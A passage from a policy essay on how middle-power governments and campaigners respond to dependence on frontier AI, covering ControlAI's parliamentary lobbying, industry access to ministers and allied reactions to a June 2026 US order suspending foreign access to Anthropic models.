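*Building Digital Infrastructure Ready for the AI Era* (Project Liberty Institute, 2026) draws on a year of interviews and surveys with officials in 13 countries, including Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. Its main finding is that none of these governments believes it can achieve "full-stack" sovereignty, meaning control of every layer of AI. The officials thought this would take too much money, talent and infrastructure for one middle power.

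The officials already accept, as Woodward and Rogoyski do, that independence is out of reach, so experts no longer need to prove it. It is less clear what the officials conclude from this. Project Liberty Institute recommends openness and collaboration, but an official who holds the same belief could equally conclude that the country should sign with an American supplier, or that nothing is worth trying. The 13 countries also did not include Britain, Australia or South Korea, which are important cases. South Korea's science ministry told Bloomberg that its goal is to be one of the world's three AI superpowers.

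Bloomberg's survey covered governments on three continents and drew on official responses, interviews and public documents. It was published on the day of the American order and describes the situation before it. Governments increasingly feared that the United States and China would sideline them, and Canada, Japan and the EU had already sought access to Anthropic's Mythos to protect their banks. But Crawford and colleagues found that many leaders worried most about jobs. Australia was setting up a forum on AI with employers and unions, and Britain had launched a Future of Work Unit. Japan, which is short of workers, saw AI more as a remedy than a threat.

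Budgets help show which governments give AI priority, since ministers have every reason to sound determined when journalists ask about it. South Korea more than tripled its AI budget for 2026, to 9.9 trillion won ($6.7 billion), or about $130 per person. The Dutch government told Bloomberg that it wanted to depend less on countries outside Europe, and its plans included €200 million for an "AI factory" and €30 million for research on ethics and social effects, about €13 per person in total. These items are only part of Dutch spending, so the comparison is unfair, but counting the rest is unlikely to close a gap that large. The Philippines had no major AI project, despite a World Bank estimate that AI could displace 19% of its jobs.

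### How AI becomes a party issue

A policy that depends on one party may not survive that party's defeat. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) is the best study of how politicians divide over AI, and it covers the United States. Its survey, a follow-up to Schiff and Schiff's email experiment, went to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and drew answers from 129 offices in 44 states. The study also examines debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois between 2019 and 2022.

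They found broad support in both parties, even for regulation, because neither party yet owned the issue. They identify four things that can trigger a partisan split:

- the definition of the problem, since AI as a rights issue appeals to different people from AI as a race with China;
- the policy tool, since binding rules divide parties more than a task force does;
- the people who speak for it, since both parties will listen to an academic, while a civil rights group or a technology executive may put one of them off;
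- the policy area it belongs to, since some areas, such as criminal justice, are already partisan.

Supporters of a bill could use this vagueness for what Jacobson and colleagues call subsystem shopping, which means taking a new issue to whichever established policy area offers the least resistance. This became harder as AI got tied to subjects that parties already fought over, lobbyists became better organised, and legislators moved from studying AI to regulating it.

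The response rate was very low, at under 2%, and the legislators who replied were probably more interested in AI than the rest. The case studies cover only bills that passed, which makes cooperation look more common than it was. American parties also don't correspond closely to parties elsewhere. NatCen, a British social research organisation, cites American evidence that conservatives tend to see AI as risky yet oppose regulating it, but notes that most studies of politics and attitudes to AI come from outside Britain.

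The four triggers are still a useful checklist for an access deal. A government could present the same contract as defence procurement, industrial policy or help for hospitals, and each choice brings in different allies and opponents. Relying on special visas for foreign engineers would be reckless, because the deal could easily get caught up in the dispute over immigration. In an Ipsos poll in July, 78% of Reform UK supporters named immigration as an important issue, compared with 9% of Green supporters. A government with a secure majority might push the deal through anyway, but the next government could cancel it.

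### From opinion to cabinet decisions

Opinion data are most useful for predicting what ministers will say and which political risks they will avoid. If voters worry about jobs and fake content, ministers will probably talk about those, and a forum with trade unions is an easy way to show concern. If most people would oppose a data centre nearby, MPs for the affected areas will hear about it. Few voters would notice a supply contract that involves no local construction, so the public is unlikely to stop it or demand it, and the decision will depend mainly on the treasury and on Washington. This might encourage Leicht, who wants to keep precise policies out of campaigns, but it also means that a minister who does nothing about access loses no votes.

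Polls can't show whether a cabinet will fund an AI strategy. They mostly measure opinion on AI alone, while a cabinet compares it with other uses of the money. They also count every respondent equally, although one finance minister can have more influence than several hundred worried MPs. South Korea and the Netherlands both said they wanted more control over AI, but no one could have predicted their budgets from those statements.

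Surveys are an even weaker guide to whether support will last. The share of Britons who named defence and foreign affairs fell from 24% in January to 13% in June, then rose to 18% in July. Governments do not rewrite their defence plans that quickly, because they have signed contracts and allies expect them to keep their promises. If a government paid for AI access through the defence budget, the spending would get some of the same protection, even if only 2% of voters mentioned AI.

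## Records of expert briefings and industry lobbying

Voters rarely mention AI to pollsters unprompted, so most of the pressure on ministers to act on it comes from campaigners, researchers and companies. Their efforts leave records, such as lists of supporters, parliamentary amendments and registers of ministers' meetings. These records show how politicians behave outside an experiment, but they have no control group, and campaigners wrote many of them.

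### ControlAI in Westminster

ControlAI wants governments to prevent superintelligence, a hypothetical form of AI that would surpass people and escape their control. Andrea (2026), writing for the group, describes an "awareness gap" much like the one Leicht describes, and argues that countries will not make the real sacrifices needed to tackle the problem until their decision-makers understand it. The group therefore approaches lawmakers one at a time. Its staff write to politicians they have never met, brief those who agree to a meeting and ask them to sign a public statement. They then encourage signatories to speak out and to raise the issue through questions, debates and amendments.

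The four-sentence British statement cites extinction warnings by AI scientists and company heads, describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, and calls for the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. According to an evaluation by lgonza and a co-author, 125 politicians had signed by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat in Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three full-time staff had recruited them over sixteen months, holding more than 160 meetings. Among politicians who did not already support the campaign, about 48.5% signed after a meeting.

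Even if that rate applied to all 160 meetings, it would account for only about 78 signatories. The other 47 or so probably signed without a briefing or supported the campaign before they had one. According to the evaluation, emails from constituents produced only five to ten signatures. Many of the rest may have come through colleagues, which would fit the account that García Martínez, the campaign's lead briefer, gives in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. She found the first supporters the hardest to win. The number of supporters then grew steadily from about 10 to between 40 and 50, after which supporters began introducing their colleagues and meetings became easier to get. Zelizer's briefings spread in a similar way between legislators who shared an office.

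The published totals suggest that recruitment had slowed, although García Martínez, whose account runs to February 2026, describes the message as spreading faster and faster. The campaign passed 100 supporters around December 2025 and reached 125 in early May, a gain of about five a month, compared with an average of nearly eight a month over the whole period. At the end of July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still put the figure at "more than 125". Staff may have been busy with amendments and other countries, or they may have run out of lawmakers who were easy to persuade.

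### What the briefers think worked

García Martínez gave 140 introductory briefings, 126 to politicians in person and the rest to their staff. She found that politicians' reactions depended less on whether they were Labour or Conservative, which she had expected to matter, than on whether they had studied computer science or worked on another problem that needs international coordination, such as climate change. She gave everyone the same message, because lawmakers stop trusting campaigners who change their argument to suit the audience. She also advises briefers to admit when a question is outside their expertise, since Parliament is full of confident people trying to influence its members.

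After one parliamentarian interrupted her to ask what a single lawmaker could do about such a huge problem, she began suggesting practical next steps earlier in her meetings. She also learned to accept offers of coffee, even when time is short. When an MP offered to queue for coffee before a short meeting that was already running late, she declined but her colleague accepted. The colleague later explained that people who rush through their talking points seem to be selling something.

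García Martínez's most surprising result is that more than 100 politicians signed a statement containing the word "extinction", although the staffers and MPs who saw an early version had told her team that nobody would. This shows that the word did not stop politicians from signing, but not that it helped. A milder text might have attracted more signatures, and ControlAI did not test the two against each other, whereas Schiff and Schiff did test different versions of their emails. García Martínez also accepts that deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress made lawmakers more receptive. Her advice is sensible, but she gave the briefings herself, and about half of those who heard them did not sign.

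### Comparison with eight other campaigns

lgonza's evaluation compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Six of these also recruited parliamentarians. The last column below divides each campaign's yearly recruitment by its number of parliamentary staff.

| Campaign | Supporters | Period | Per year | Parliamentary staff | Per staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | 94 | about 3 | 31 |
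| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 | 1–2 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| The Big Ask (climate law) | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 10–20 | 6–12 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | about 50 | 3 years | 17 | 0.5–2, informal | 8–33 |
| Conservative Environment Network | 130 at its peak | 15 years | 9 | 3–5 | 2–3 |
| Results UK (international development) | 375 | 40 years | 9 | 6–8 | 1–2 |

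In the other two campaigns, Greenpeace collected 223,737 pledges from voters, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign used an online form to sign up 1,152 local councillors in two months. Neither campaign targeted parliamentarians in the same way.

ControlAI recruited quickly, at a rate similar to that of the People's Pledge, whose chairman was a wealthy Labour donor and whose early signatories included Boris Johnson. The evidence that ControlAI's method is unusually efficient is weaker. The evaluation says that ControlAI won more endorsements per staff member than Zero Hour, but Zero Hour may have done as well or better on the evaluation's own figures. Zero Hour also had more than 75,000 registered supporters to press MPs, so neither staff figure captures all the work.

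Averaging recruitment over a campaign's whole life also favors young campaigns. Results UK, for example, might have recruited rapidly in its first sixteen months, but the table would not show it. ControlAI's rate also depends on the starting date. The evaluation counts from December 2024, but García Martínez says that briefings began that September. Counting from September would lengthen the period from sixteen months to twenty and lower the rate from 94 a year to 75.

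The evaluators rate signing ControlAI's statement as a serious commitment, and a politician who talks about extinction does risk ridicule. But the statement only asks the government to do what it has already promised, so it is fairly easy for a Labour MP to support and convenient for an opposition MP.

The evaluators declare a conflict of interest. They belong to the Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and has some ControlAI staff among its founders. ControlAI also supplied data and was able to comment on a draft. The evaluators published their work for criticism and say they don't know how many signatories would have reached similar views anyway. They still recommend more funding for ControlAI as one of the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction. That conclusion goes far beyond what a comparison of recruitment rates can support.

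### What the signatures led to

The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. In March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors tabled an amendment to a cyber security bill. The amendment, which ControlAI helped draft, would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI models in an emergency. In September, Sobel introduced a separate bill to ban superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. The Commons scheduled its first main-chamber debate on regulating advanced AI for 19 November (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*).

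The government refused the ban even though it would apparently have given up little by agreeing. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, since it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law stood in the way. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that he therefore saw no need to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A lawyer told Breese that this overstated the legal position. But if 70 parliamentarians cannot persuade a minister to prohibit something he thinks nobody in the country can do, a similar letter is unlikely to persuade the Treasury to spend several billion pounds.

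AI has nevertheless risen on the government's agenda. Burnham promised to put it "centre stage" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, and the AI minister now attends cabinet. ControlAI briefed the prime minister's office and may deserve some credit, but Breese describes other causes. AI agents had attacked government systems in Australia, the United States and Canada, and a researcher had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Any of these events might have got a new prime minister's attention even without briefings.

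Signatures are also a poor guide to how long support will last. The Conservative Environment Network fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 election, in which the Conservatives lost heavily. ControlAI's list should last longer because it is cross-party and nearly half of its Westminster signatories are peers, who don't face elections. But even if the list lasts, a future government could ignore it as easily as the current one has.

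### Canada and Germany

ControlAI's work in Canada relies on one person, Samuel Buteau, who used to work on AI safety with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In his retrospective *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, written under the name Ishual (2026), Buteau counts more than 200 briefings since July 2025. The briefings reached over 135 lawmakers, nearly a third of the Canadian Parliament, and more than 40 parliamentarians publicly support his statement.

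If he had briefed all 40 supporters, about 30% of the people he briefed would have signed, compared with 48.5% in Britain. But the Canadian statement became public only in June 2026, and its signatories call for more than the British ones did, including an international ban on superintelligence with inspections. The count may also include people he never met, since one supporter listed in ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* signed on behalf of the Bloc Québécois MPs.

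The campaign has also reached Canada's parliamentary committees. ControlAI lists appearances before two committees in the Senate and two in the House of Commons. According to the House record, the AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy advised one of the House committees to prevent the development of superintelligence on Canadian soil. Unlike a signature, a hearing puts an argument on the official record and makes members of several parties listen to it, but it doesn't commit the government to anything.

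ControlAI's campaign in Germany is at a much earlier stage. ControlAI entered its aims in the German parliament's lobbying register in January 2026, and by March its only staff member there and Buteau had together briefed more than 100 lawmakers. In April, however, the German version of its *Campaign Statement* listed one supporter, Matthias David Mieves, and still said that "Canada" should negotiate a treaty. The briefings show that the method of getting meetings works in other countries, but there is too little evidence from Germany to say the same about winning support.

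### Which lessons apply to access

Experts who want governments to secure access to frontier AI can copy much of the method. A small team without contacts can get meetings, and one message for all parties seems to work. Lawmakers also need a next step. They might ask the finance minister which public services would stop if an American supplier withdrew its model.

The request itself is much harder to copy. ControlAI can succeed by getting many lawmakers to each do something small, without asking them to find money, whereas an access deal depends on a few ministers who have to give something up. By Putnam's logic, a public campaign could even make the terms worse. A few private meetings with treasury officials would probably do more to secure access than another 50 signatures.

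The same person can support both causes. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who leads the ControlAI campaign in the Lords, complained to Ahmed that Britain was "completely reliant on American and Chinese AI models". For her, success would include both serious investment in sovereign AI and formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat. Her position is consistent, since a country can want more control over today's models and a ban on far more powerful ones. It could become harder to maintain later, because Sobel's bill would prohibit deploying and operating superintelligence as well as developing it. If a future frontier model met the bill's definition, British firms could not lawfully use it even if the US government allowed them to.

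### Who meets ministers

lgonza's evaluation counts at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the AI industry from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. More than 50 organisations had access to ministers, and 12 of them hired outside lobbying firms. ControlAI, which was briefing backbenchers during this period, had about one meeting with ministers.

The evaluation counts 314 meetings with industry, or about five a week, at DSIT, the science and technology department that leads on AI. Google and its AI company DeepMind alone had 37. The evaluation reports 8.7 industry voices for every non-industry voice, but it also counts 28 non-industry voices in total, which would make the ratio about 11 to 1, so its categories don't quite match.

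These counts leave out meetings with special advisers, ordinary MPs and officials, so the true totals are higher. They also don't show what anyone said or whether it changed a decision. The evaluators point out that meeting companies is part of a minister's job. A government that wanted guaranteed access to a frontier model would have to negotiate with the developer, and those talks would appear in the same register as a company's attempt to weaken regulation. Frequent contact also doesn't guarantee influence, since the lobbyists in the American experiments had no detectable effect on legislators' public positions.

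Still, a ratio like this is a problem for a government that has to judge what access is worth. Most of what its ministers hear about the product comes from people who sell it or build on it. The independent experts who could check those claims mostly talk to backbenchers, who have no authority to sign contracts.

### When the messenger sells the product

Ministers tend to discount what sellers tell them, which is reasonable under Bayes' rule. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 30% chance that frontier AI will soon be essential to the economy. A company that sells it would probably say so in any case, perhaps with a probability of 90% if it is true and 80% if it is false, so hearing the claim should raise the minister's estimate only to about 33%. An independent testing body might say the same thing with a probability of 80% if it is true and 20% if it is false, which should raise the estimate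 to about 63%.

A visit from a seller can even make a minister more sceptical of the seller's claim, if the minister believes that company heads visit most often when sales are disappointing. If the chance of a visit is 60% when the claim is true and 90% when it is false, a visit lowers the minister's estimate that the claim is true from 30% to 22%. This may be why visits by the heads of AI companies made some European policymakers warier, as Leicht reports, though his account is only one observer's impression.

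Companies don't usually advertise that their products could kill people, which is a reason to find their warnings about danger more convincing. ControlAI's statement relies on this when it cites company heads. But a company that calls its model dangerous is also saying that it is powerful, and it may hope to influence the rules that follow. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, an Associated Press report carried in Global News, raised the question of what AI companies had to gain when they issued new warnings in September 2026. The claim that a country needs guaranteed access is even less convincing, because it most obviously serves the seller's interest.

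The same problem affects domestic industry. In July 2026, Bitkom's *AGI Preparedness zur nationalen Priorität machen* (2026) urged Germany to make it a national priority to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly all mental tasks. Bitkom, an association of technology companies, considers it plausible but not certain that AGI will arrive between 2030 and 2040, or sooner. In June, another industry body, the KI Bundesverband, had asked for a national AI safety institute and for Germany and Europe to build their own AI for cyber defence, according to the Bundestag Lobbyregister's *Schaffung eines AI Safety Institut* (2026). A statement in the Lobbyregister makes the same case by pointing out that Europe had no access to Anthropic's Mythos, which had completed a simulated attack on a company network. Many experts with no commercial interest would agree,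 but a German finance official will notice that German AI companies would get the contracts.

An independent academic may be the best person to persuade a minister to pay for access, but Pierson's and Patashnik's work suggests that firms that depend on it will probably lobby harder to keep the money in the next budget. A government could use both by taking its estimate of the need from independent testers and designing the scheme to benefit many firms rather than one supplier.

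### Evidence sessions and tabletop exercises

British MPs have had at least one independent briefing about access to AI. In July 2026, Oxford researchers spoke to them during Evidence Week, an event run by the charity Sense about Science. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) summarises their argument. Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1% of the world total. Foreign cloud companies run most of the rest of the capacity in Britain through their own management software, so they or their governments could disable the machines remotely. The researchers recommended national control of the computing that critical functions need, and a consortium with countries such as Canada, France, Japan and South Korea to develop advanced AI.

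A day after the briefing, the Commons science committee published a report warning that Britain might not be able to rely even on its allies for technology. The Oxford Martin School says that the report closely echoes its research. The briefing can't have caused the report, because a committee needs more than a day to write one. The American cut-off the month before had given both groups the same reason to worry. The timing is not evidence that the researchers influenced the committee, though they may have done so through earlier contacts.

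Tabletop exercises are another way to reach officials. Participants play ministers or company heads in an invented crisis and make decisions as the organisers release new information. An exercise on access might begin with an American order to suspend a model that hospitals and banks use. The finance, foreign and digital ministries would then have to agree who calls Washington and who pays for a replacement. Exercises probably have an advantage over briefings because officials discover for themselves that nobody is in charge or that no plan exists. This fits Kingdon's view that a proposal has to be ready before the crisis. But no published trial seems to show that officials who took part in an AI exercise later spent more or prepared better than those who didn't. Organisers can easily collect enthusiastic feedback on the day, but it is weak evidence that the next budget will change.

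### New money for expert work

Philanthropists have started to fund more of this work. The Astralis Foundation ran a call for proposals with Macroscopic Ventures, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, which closed on 23 October 2026. It offers about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Its five themes are "recognizing the stakes", building leverage, using that leverage to make AI safer, helping the great powers coordinate, and growing the field. The foundation's stated aim is a safer AI transition, and it wants middle powers to remain relevant for that purpose.

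The call names ten countries as examples, including Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore. Split equally, the money would give each about $1 million, enough to employ perhaps five or six people for a year. That is several times the one person ControlAI has in Canada, but far fewer than work in the government affairs teams of more than 50 companies and organisations in London alone.

The call's six advisers include Leicht, Bengio and Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford initiative that briefed MPs. A funder needs expert advice, but in such a small field this could favour arguments the advisers already make. The foundation expected final decisions to take up to eight weeks, so the grants have no results yet. It could still design them to provide more evidence than earlier campaigns did. If a briefing or exercise had more volunteers than places, the organisers could choose officials by lot,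 then check a year later which departments had a costed plan for losing access.

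## The American cut-off of June 2026 and how allied leaders responded

On 12 June 2026, an American order cut off allied governments' access to two frontier models without warning. Access to the more widely sold one returned nineteen days later. Leicht had predicted a year earlier that no single event would alarm middle powers enough to make them change course. The order is the best test of that prediction so far.

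### From Mythos Preview to the order

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. The company limited it to selected customers because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than human experts, according to *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (Gillies and Ma, 2026). Foreign governments wanted the model for the same reason, and Canada, Japan and the EU asked for access to protect their banks. According to a Brookings commentary on the cut-off, foreign diplomats were already frustrated with Project Glasswing, the programme that decided who got the model. On 13 May, Leicht warned in the essay *Cut Off* that access to frontier AI would soon be scarce and selective.

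In early June the requests seemed to have worked. Anthropic widened access to 150 organisations around the world, according to Tom's Hardware (*US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*). Winter-Levy and colleagues write that the recipients included governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. The EU also got an offer after weeks of negotiation. On 9 June, Anthropic released two newer models. Mythos 5 went mostly to vetted organisations, while anyone could use Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards.

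The order came three days later. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says it arrived at 5:21pm Washington time on a Friday and covered all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly check its customers' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models remained available.

Washington relaxed the restrictions in stages, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On 26 June, Anthropic said it could release Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies. At about the same time, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request. The Commerce Department lifted the Anthropic order on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day, but Anthropic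 was still working with the government to restore foreign partners' access to Mythos 5. The government later dropped the limits on GPT-5.6 as well.

In his interview with 80,000 Hours on 19 June, Leicht called Fable a "red herring" in the debate about equal access, because Americans had lost it too. That was true of Fable, but a week later American organisations had access to Mythos 5 and allied ones did not, which was the kind of unequal treatment that allies had feared. The gap lasted only a few days for some partners and longer for others.

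### Why Washington acted

An administration official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, meaning it had bypassed the model's safeguards. The official wanted the models locked down until the government's security agencies had strengthened their defences, perhaps in a few weeks. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws in it. It said the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and that other companies' models could find them too.

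The order may have had other motives. *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (Martin, 2026) recounts that the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to let the American military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Reed, interviewing Leicht, cited a report in *Wired* that the order was partly a reaction to Anthropic giving Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that American officials accused of having ties to China.

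An ally trying to protect itself needs to know which of these reasons mattered most. If the order was part of a feud with Anthropic, a contract with a second American developer would offer good protection. If Washington was worried about hacking, it could restrict any American model that was good at hacking, and a second contract would help much less. If the problem was SK Telecom, allies would do better to tighten security at their own companies. The limits on GPT-5.6 are evidence that the feud doesn't fully explain the order, since OpenAI was working with the administration on projects abroad.

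Even a well-informed ally might not have seen the Anthropic order coming. Ten days earlier, the president had signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing of new models and explicitly avoided a licensing system. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, later said other departments had not reviewed the Anthropic order and did not need to. An embassy's contacts at the State Department may therefore have known nothing about it.

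### The first week

Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, responded on Sunday 14 June, during a visit to Ireland. He said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that "we will have done something wrong if we just accept this". He wanted Canada to "build out and diversify", and linked this to his goal of doubling exports to countries other than the United States. He also said that he had spoken with the French president, Emmanuel Macron, about AI for 45 minutes on Friday night. The order reached Anthropic at 11:21pm Paris time, so the two may well have talked before the news broke.

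Many accounts of the French reaction use the phrase "wake-up call". Nolan attributes it to Bruno Retailleau, a candidate in the 2027 presidential election, and the French AI and Digital Council, an official advisory body, used it in the title of its 15 June note, *Dependence Day?* (2026). Macron's comments were more mixed. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2026) quotes him as calling it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of frontier models, but criticising the order as "strictly nationalist".

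On 16 June, his prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, had promised €655 million of additional public investment in French AI so that the country would not depend on partners who could cut off its access. He also said that France's domestic intelligence agency would stop working with Palantir, an American data company, according to Arab News' *French spies drop AI giant Palantir over US overreliance fears* (2026).

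Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, had his government spend the weekend lobbying the White House for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump told the *Telegraph* that there was "zero chance" of one. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*, which relays this, does not mention Britain offering anything in return. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* adds that officials expected any relaxation to apply to every country, which gave Washington little reason to bargain with any single country.

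The G7 leaders, meeting that week in Evian, France, had lunch on 17 June with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Macron made what he called a forceful plea for the United States not to keep the best AI to itself, and warned that American companies could lose value if access to their products went on and off like a light. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reports that the talks explored giving the most advanced models to "trusted partners".

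Leaders at the summit agreed on less than that. Macron said that the G7 would create a platform for some democracies to define standards for frontier models, with a ministerial meeting planned for September, according to POLITICO's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026). Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, was at the lunch and described the consensus as "we need something". Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, saw a similar desire across Europe to do something about dependence, "whatever that is". In Kingdon's terms, there was a problem and some political will, but no proposal that everyone was ready to adopt.

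Within five days of the June order, the leaders of Canada, France and Britain had all addressed it. The chip export tiers of January 2025 had received far less attention, with most of the objections coming from ministers and officials. This is partly because all three countries were exempt from the chip limits, whereas the June order applied to everyone.

### Decisions already under way

The first test of buy-in is whether governments took notice, and the second is whether they gave anything up. Several measures that politicians and journalists linked to the cut-off predated it.

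| Measure | Announced | Commitment | Under way before 12 June? |
|---|---|---|---|
| French state authority for digital technology and AI | Mid-May | A new public body | Yes |
| EU Technological Sovereignty Package | 3 June | A target of €422bn in investment over ten years, with the financing unsettled | Yes |
| Canada's AI strategy | 4 June | A national programme | Yes |
| Britain's Sovereign AI Fund | Before the order | £500m | Yes |
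| French investment in AI | 16 June | €655m | Probably, at least in part |
| AI assistant for one million French civil servants | 16 June | About €700,000 to install | Yes, after a trial with 10,000 |
| French intelligence agency's break with Palantir | 16 June | Loss of an existing supplier | Unclear |
| G7 platform on standards | 17 June | Further meetings | AI was already on the agenda |
| EU cyber security agency's tests of Mythos 5 | September | Staff time, after months of talks | Yes, the EU was already seeking access |

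Only the French investment and the break with Palantir look like costly decisions that the order might have caused. Modern Ghana's *France powers ahead in AI development, with more funding, public service tools* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that it caused the investment. Lecornu spoke the day before VivaTech, a big technology fair in Paris, and the money was to come through France 2030, an existing investment programme. Governments rarely put together €655 million over a weekend, so it seems more likely that ministers had a package ready for the fair and that the order gave them a better argument for it.

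The cut-off's influence on the Palantir decision is harder to judge. Lecornu connected the decision with the risk of a cut-off, but distrust of the company was already spreading. A committee of British MPs had called earlier that month for the National Health Service to end its contract with Palantir, and the London mayor's office had blocked a deal between the company and the police.

The French sum is also small. It comes to less than €10 per person in France and would pay for about 2% of a one-gigawatt data centre at the price Woodward and Rogoyski give. The EU's figure is much larger but is a target for total investment. The European Commission had not said where the money would come from, and the economist Cristina Caffarra called the package "very feeble".

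Most of the statements in the table date from June because journalists were asking about the order then. The table would not include a guarantee that a ministry quietly added to a cloud contract in October. National budgets are a better place to look for such commitments.

The package was ready before the shock, which fits Kingdon's theory, but the record would look much the same if the order had changed only Lecornu's speech. A researcher would need the version of the package that ministers were planning to announce on 11 June to tell which explanation is right.

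### Was Leicht wrong about a wake-up call?

In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht wrote "I don't think so" about whether a wake-up call would come, but he also warned of controls on remote access to models. He thought the Trump administration was not very inclined to go that far yet, but said he wouldn't bet against it if he were advising a middle power.

Leicht was wrong about leaders' attention, at least in June, when a single piece of news prompted several heads of government to talk about access to AI and one of them to ask the White House for it. He told 80,000 Hours a week after the order that it had "shaken up a lot of people". He had also expected at least another year to arrange deals exchanging data centres for access.

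His pessimism about leaders' willingness to make sacrifices holds up better. The record of that summer contains few, if any, examples of leaders making major concessions to keep access. He also told 80,000 Hours that political awareness would probably always lag at least a few months behind what was necessary.

Leicht wanted the leaders to understand how fast AI was improving, but they mainly learned from the order that Washington could cut them off. Carney's rule that "it is never a good idea to have one option" applies equally to natural gas or fighter jets. A leader could follow it without any particular view of AI, and might then settle for a second supplier whose models were much worse. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, came closer to Leicht's concern when he said that national security had become a question of AI capability.

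Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that dependence on American technology was something "we have always known, but never really felt". If she is right, giving leaders more information about that dependence before June would have changed little, as Jones and Baumgartner would expect.

The order is a weak test because it affected every ally at once, so there is no unaffected country to compare them with. It also came during a year of tariffs and an American demand for Greenland, three days before a summit that had AI on its agenda, and with a French presidential election approaching. Any of these could have made leaders speak more strongly.

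The shock was mild. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, although politicians and journalists described hospitals and companies losing a tool they relied on. Customers could go back to Anthropic's older models or use a competitor's. Allied leaders might respond much more strongly if their hospitals lost a model they had used for a year while American hospitals kept it.

### After access returned

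The available evidence suggests that officials paid attention for longer than leaders did. In September, ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, began testing Mythos 5 after months of talks, which suggests that EU officials had kept asking for access. But by then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have.

Britain's AI Security Institute did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release either, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The government did not criticise Anthropic directly. A spokesperson said that the institute still worked closely with the company and had just tested a new OpenAI model. A quieter response makes sense because missing a test matters less than losing access to the product, but in June the prime minister had dealt with a gap in access.

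Winter-Levy and colleagues give the broadest judgement. At the end of October, four months after the order, they wrote that many governments "have yet to make serious moves of any kind". They want governments to do more, so they may judge harshly, but they considered investment in supply chains, models, adoption and talent, which gave a government several ways to meet their standard.

Companies seem only partly persuaded that AI sovereignty matters, though their lobbying could keep a treasury paying for it. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, said that almost nobody had taken the idea of a cut-off seriously until that weekend. *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’* (Birchall, 2026) also cites a survey by CUDO Compute, a cloud company, in which 43% of British organisations put cost and performance above sovereignty. Warner thought that most of the executives he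 spoke to still had those priorities.

The way the episode ended may also have made governments less willing to pay. Fable 5 returned to every country on the same day, whether its government had lobbied, announced spending or done nothing. The timing roughly matched the "few weeks" that the official had mentioned to Axios at the start, and more than 80 cyber security leaders, at companies including Nvidia and Adobe, had also called for an end to the restrictions. It is therefore unclear whether allies' pleas made any difference, and a finance minister could reasonably conclude that waiting is the cheapest response to a cut-off.

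The earlier insurance example shows how this could happen. A minister who sees a 4% chance of a £50bn loss has an expected loss of £2bn. Suppose the events of June convince the minister that the chance of a cut-off is 50%, but also that it would last only a few weeks and cost £2bn. The expected loss falls to £1bn. The minister is now much more aware of the risk but less willing to pay £5bn to insure against it. Experts who want to use June 2026 as an argument therefore have to explain why the next cut-off might last longer.

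### Support for access or for sovereign projects

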